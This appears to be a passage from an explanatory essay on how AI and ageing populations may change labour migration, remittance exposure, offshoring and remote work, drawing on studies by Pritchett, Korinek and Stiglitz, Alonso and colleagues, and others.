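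Rich countries could also draw more workers from their own populations. Pritchett calculates that Europe's worker shortage would fall from about 150 million to 75 million if people of each age and sex worked as much as they do in the three countries where they work most. In Germany, 72 per cent of people aged 65 to 69 would then have or be seeking a job, compared with 21 per cent now.

AI could supply manual workers without any advance in robotics, by freeing office workers to take manual jobs. Take a country with 60 office workers and 40 people in care, building and other manual jobs. If ageing shrinks both groups by 15 per cent, 51 and 34 remain, and the country has six fewer manual workers than the 40 it needs. But if AI lets 45 people do the office work that 60 used to do, six office workers could fill the gap. Many would resist the change, and not all could do the work. But displaced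 American factory workers moved into local service jobs, often at lower pay, and each displaced worker who takes such a job leaves one fewer vacancy for a migrant.

### Robots and voters

Robots might do the manual work too. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey published in 2018 in which AI researchers estimated when machines would outperform people. On average, they predicted 2024 for translating languages, 2027 for driving a truck and 2031 for working in a shop. Software now does much of the translation work, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. Lifting patients and repairing old houses are harder to automate, because each task differs from the last and a mistake can injure someone.

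In the joint article, Clemens calls it denial to expect "tender, empathetic robots" to replace workers, but offers no evidence about what robots will be able to do by 2050. Hirsch concludes more cautiously that it is too soon to say migrants will not be needed. That judgement relies partly on researchers who in 2025 expected employers to take decades to fully integrate AI, and AI has improved quickly since. Care workers' skills look safer than clerks' skills for at least the next few years.

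Even if employers want migrants, voters may not let them in. Britain's population is ageing, yet in 2025 its government stopped employers from recruiting care workers abroad. In the published version of his article, *Global Labor Mobility between Shrinking and Growing Labor Forces* (2026), Pritchett admits that countries have not found a politically acceptable way to let more workers in. He hopes voters would accept more of them on time-limited visas. But in West Germany after 1973, many guest workers stayed for good once they knew they could not come back if they left.

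Italy shows that a government can restrict some migration and still recruit workers from abroad. It has set quotas for nearly 500,000 foreign workers from 2026 to 2028. Its labour minister, Marina Calderone, expects at least three million workers to retire over five years. Even if employers fill every quota, they will gain about 170,000 workers a year while about 600,000 retire.

### Do closed borders cause needless automation?

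Pritchett thinks immigration controls have encouraged firms to replace workers. In *The Future of Jobs Is Facing One, Maybe Two, of the Biggest…* (2019), he compares them with a quota on imported sugar. In 1987 American quotas kept the domestic price at 48.1 cents a kilogram, when imported sugar would have cost 18.5 cents, which had the same effect as a 160 per cent tariff. By the same reasoning, a border that keeps wages at five times what similar workers earn elsewhere acts like a 400 per cent tariff on labour.

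Firms respond to the price of labor they face. Engineers and inventors are among the world's scarcest workers, and people with little schooling are among the most plentiful. Yet technology companies pay engineers to develop driverless vehicles, and Walmart planned to spend $11 billion on store upgrades, including self-checkouts and machines that clean floors and unload trucks. Pritchett argues that firms would invest in something more useful if more people could come and do this work. Brookings' *People over robots*, which introduces a 2023 discussion of his ideas, sums up his argument by describing automation as a choice people make.

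Tomato growers mechanised when the braceros left, which supports the first half of the argument. It is less clear whether such machines are a waste, because tomato harvesters spared people a hard job, and a machine designed for places where labour is expensive can become cheap enough to use anywhere.

The argument fits office work less well. If software can do an hour of clerical work for 50 cents, it undercuts a clerk earning $3 an hour in Manila as well as one earning $30 in Chicago. The software would still be cheaper if the Manila clerk were allowed to move to Chicago. Opening borders might slow the invention of care robots, but it cannot remove AI that already exists.

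### When cheap labour stops being an advantage

AI could also make the origin country poorer, which would give people more reason to leave. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that many developing countries depend on plentiful labour or natural resources for their income from world trade, and that AI could reduce the need for both.

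Suppose sewing a shirt takes an hour. A worker in a poor country earns $2 for it and shipping costs $1, so the shirt reaches a rich country for $3. A worker in the rich country would charge $20. Once a machine there can sew the shirt for $2.50, the poor country keeps the order only if its workers accept less than $1.50. Their pay falls by more than a quarter or the factory closes, even though no machine has entered their country.

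AI can worsen a country's terms of trade, meaning that the price of what it sells falls relative to the price of what it buys. When a machine enriches some people and hurts others within one country, the government can tax the winners to compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz note that no government can do this across borders. Emigration is one of the few ways people in a losing country could share in the gains, provided the winning country admits them.

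The danger is greatest for countries that hoped to grow as South Korea and China did. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Technological Advancement But Only for a Privileged Few* notes that dozens of countries escaped poverty by exporting goods made with cheap labour. That route may be narrowing just as a large number of young people in developing economies reach working age. The *Trendlines June 2026 Newsletter* from CSIS, an American think tank, puts the number at 1.2 billion. Korinek and Stiglitz stress how uncertain all this is. They expect some countries, such as China, to gain, and think AI could help farmers and service firms elsewhere.

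Alonso and colleagues put similar ideas into a model with one rich and one poor country. By "robots" they mean any machine or program that can readily replace workers. When robots improve, the gap between the countries can widen in three ways:

- The rich country uses more robots because its wages are higher, so it gains more from each improvement. If robots produce 10 per cent of its output and 2 per cent of the poor country's, making them half as productive again raises output by about 5 per cent in one and 1 per cent in the other.
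- Investors move money to the rich country to pay for robots and the buildings and equipment that go with them. Output in the poor country can fall for a time.
- If robots mainly replace unskilled workers, the goods those workers make become cheaper. The poor country specialises in such goods, so its income may fall for good.

The United Nations Development Programme gives a related warning in *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), recalling that most countries were poor before the Industrial Revolution split the world into rich and poor.

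The model does not allow emigration, so its implications for migration have to be inferred. An unskilled migrant's gain from moving depends on the gap in unskilled pay between the two countries, which can shrink even as the gap in average income grows. Suppose that average income in the rich country rises from 100 to 150 while unskilled pay falls from 50 to 40. In the poor country, average income stays at 20 and unskilled pay falls from 10 to 9. The gap in average income grows from 80 to 130, but an unskilled migrant's gain shrinks from 40 to 31.

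The rich country may also tighten its immigration rules. In this example, unskilled pay there falls from 50 to 27 per cent of average income. Timmer and Williamson found that a fall in this ratio was the best predictor of tighter immigration rules before 1930. Poor workers would then have more reason to leave home, but fewer employers abroad would want to hire them and more voters would oppose their entry.

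Whether displaced workers can gain by moving abroad depends on which workers AI replaces. Alonso and colleagues assume it will mainly replace unskilled workers, which fits industrial robots better than today's generative AI. If AI instead makes office work cheap and leaves care and construction to people, pay for manual work in rich countries could rise, and unskilled migrants would then gain more from moving than they do now.

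### Exposure through remittances

Emigrants already working abroad support many people who never leave. If AI causes these emigrants to lose their pay, their families could lose income even if nobody at home uses AI. Murugan and colleagues tried to measure this risk for 19 countries where remittances exceed 10 per cent of national income.

They took the total remittances each country received, usually in 2024, and divided them among the countries they came from. Few governments record where remittances originate, so they used World Bank estimates for 2021, which are based on where each country's emigrants live. When they then took account of how exposed the source countries are to AI, exposure rose for 18 of the 19 receiving countries.

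Tajikistan is the clearest case. It received $6.8 billion in remittances in 2024, equal to 48 per cent of its national income, and about 79 per cent of the money came from Russia. Tajikistan's own exposure is 0.222, which puts it in roughly the lowest fifth of countries. The adjustment raises it to 0.300, higher than in about three quarters of countries.

That figure probably overstates the change. Russia's exposure is 0.298 and that of Germany, another source of remittances, is 0.333. An average across the countries that the remittances come from would be about 0.300, but it would give no weight to income earned in Tajikistan. Counting remittances as 48 per cent of income and domestic earnings as the rest gives an exposure of about 0.26, close to Colombia's direct exposure.

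A more serious problem is that Russia's average exposure includes accountants and civil servants, while many Tajiks in Russia work on building sites. Murugan and colleagues find that jobs needing strength and stamina are among the least exposed. If office jobs score 0.40 and other jobs 0.15, as in the earlier example, and nine in ten migrants do manual work, their average exposure is 0.175. Remittances could then make Tajikistan less exposed to AI than it would be without them.

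AI could still hurt migrants in manual jobs indirectly. Russian office workers who lose income may buy fewer new homes, and some may compete with migrants for work driving taxis or delivering parcels. In Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, remittances equal about a quarter of national income, and more than 80 per cent of the money comes from the United States. A slump in American pay for manual work, whatever its cause, would hurt all three countries at once. Families there would receive less money from abroad just as it became harder for another relative to find work in the United States.

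### Has AI changed who moves?

There is very little evidence on this yet. The most direct is in *AI-Motivated Skilled Migration from Overseas in the European Union*, an April 2026 working paper by Grabowska, Reinold and Rahimli. It analyses a survey from the first half of 2025, which covered 1,280 migrants from outside the European Union who had moved to Austria, Germany, the Netherlands or Poland. More than three quarters of them were highly skilled.

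The migrants rated, from 0 to 100, how much opportunities for AI-related work and training had mattered in their decision to leave home and in their choice of destination. Grabowska and colleagues averaged the four answers and classed the roughly 22 per cent who scored at least 50 as "AI-motivated". This group was more satisfied than the others with how employers recognised their skills, scoring 74 on average against 58, and rated the quality of their jobs higher, at 73 against 59.

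The results held after allowing for age, education, country and employment, but they do not show that AI caused the moves or the satisfaction. Some people may give high ratings to everything. The researchers recruited migrants through social media, an online survey platform and their own contacts, so the 22 per cent may not apply to skilled migrants in general. Everyone in the survey had already moved, so the survey cannot show whether AI increased migration.

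The survey also measured how much the chance to work with AI attracts people, and had no question about whether AI had cost anyone a job. It is therefore evidence that AI creates openings for some skilled people, much as new copper mines in Michigan did for Cornish miners. Grabowska and colleagues cite similar evidence from Giesing, who found that German areas where employers wanted more AI skills also had more migration, among less skilled people as well as specialists.

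Counts of skilled visas for 2026 will be hard to interpret because the United States and Britain have both recently raised the cost or the pay threshold for skilled workers. If fewer programmers arrive, the cause could be the new rules, weaker demand or AI. A better test would compare occupations that face the same visa rules but differ in exposure to AI, such as bookkeepers and civil engineers.

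### Working abroad without leaving home

Some people can sell their work to a richer country without moving. A designer in Nairobi who works online for a client in London needs no visa and pays Nairobi rents. This could be better for her neighbours than if she emigrated. Either way she stops competing for local jobs, but if she stays she also spends her income in local shops.

Hirsch expects more kinds of work to become possible to do remotely, partly because of AI. Translation tools, for instance, could let people work for clients whose language they speak badly. Voters may also object less to foreign workers they never meet, even though those workers still compete with local people.

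Most work that can be done remotely from another country is also work that AI can learn to do. Outsourced jobs on a large online marketplace fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared. Hirsch thinks AI will eventually limit the offshoring of software development and customer service, because firms in rich countries can automate the work instead of sending it abroad. Care, building and maintenance jobs are safer largely because they must be done in person, so they do not help a worker who cannot get a visa.

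Remote work can also make it worthwhile to move to a cheaper country. An office worker in London who keeps a few clients after losing a job could live on much less in Lisbon or Bangkok. Moving lowers living costs but doesn't bring in new clients, so it helps only workers who can keep some income after they move.
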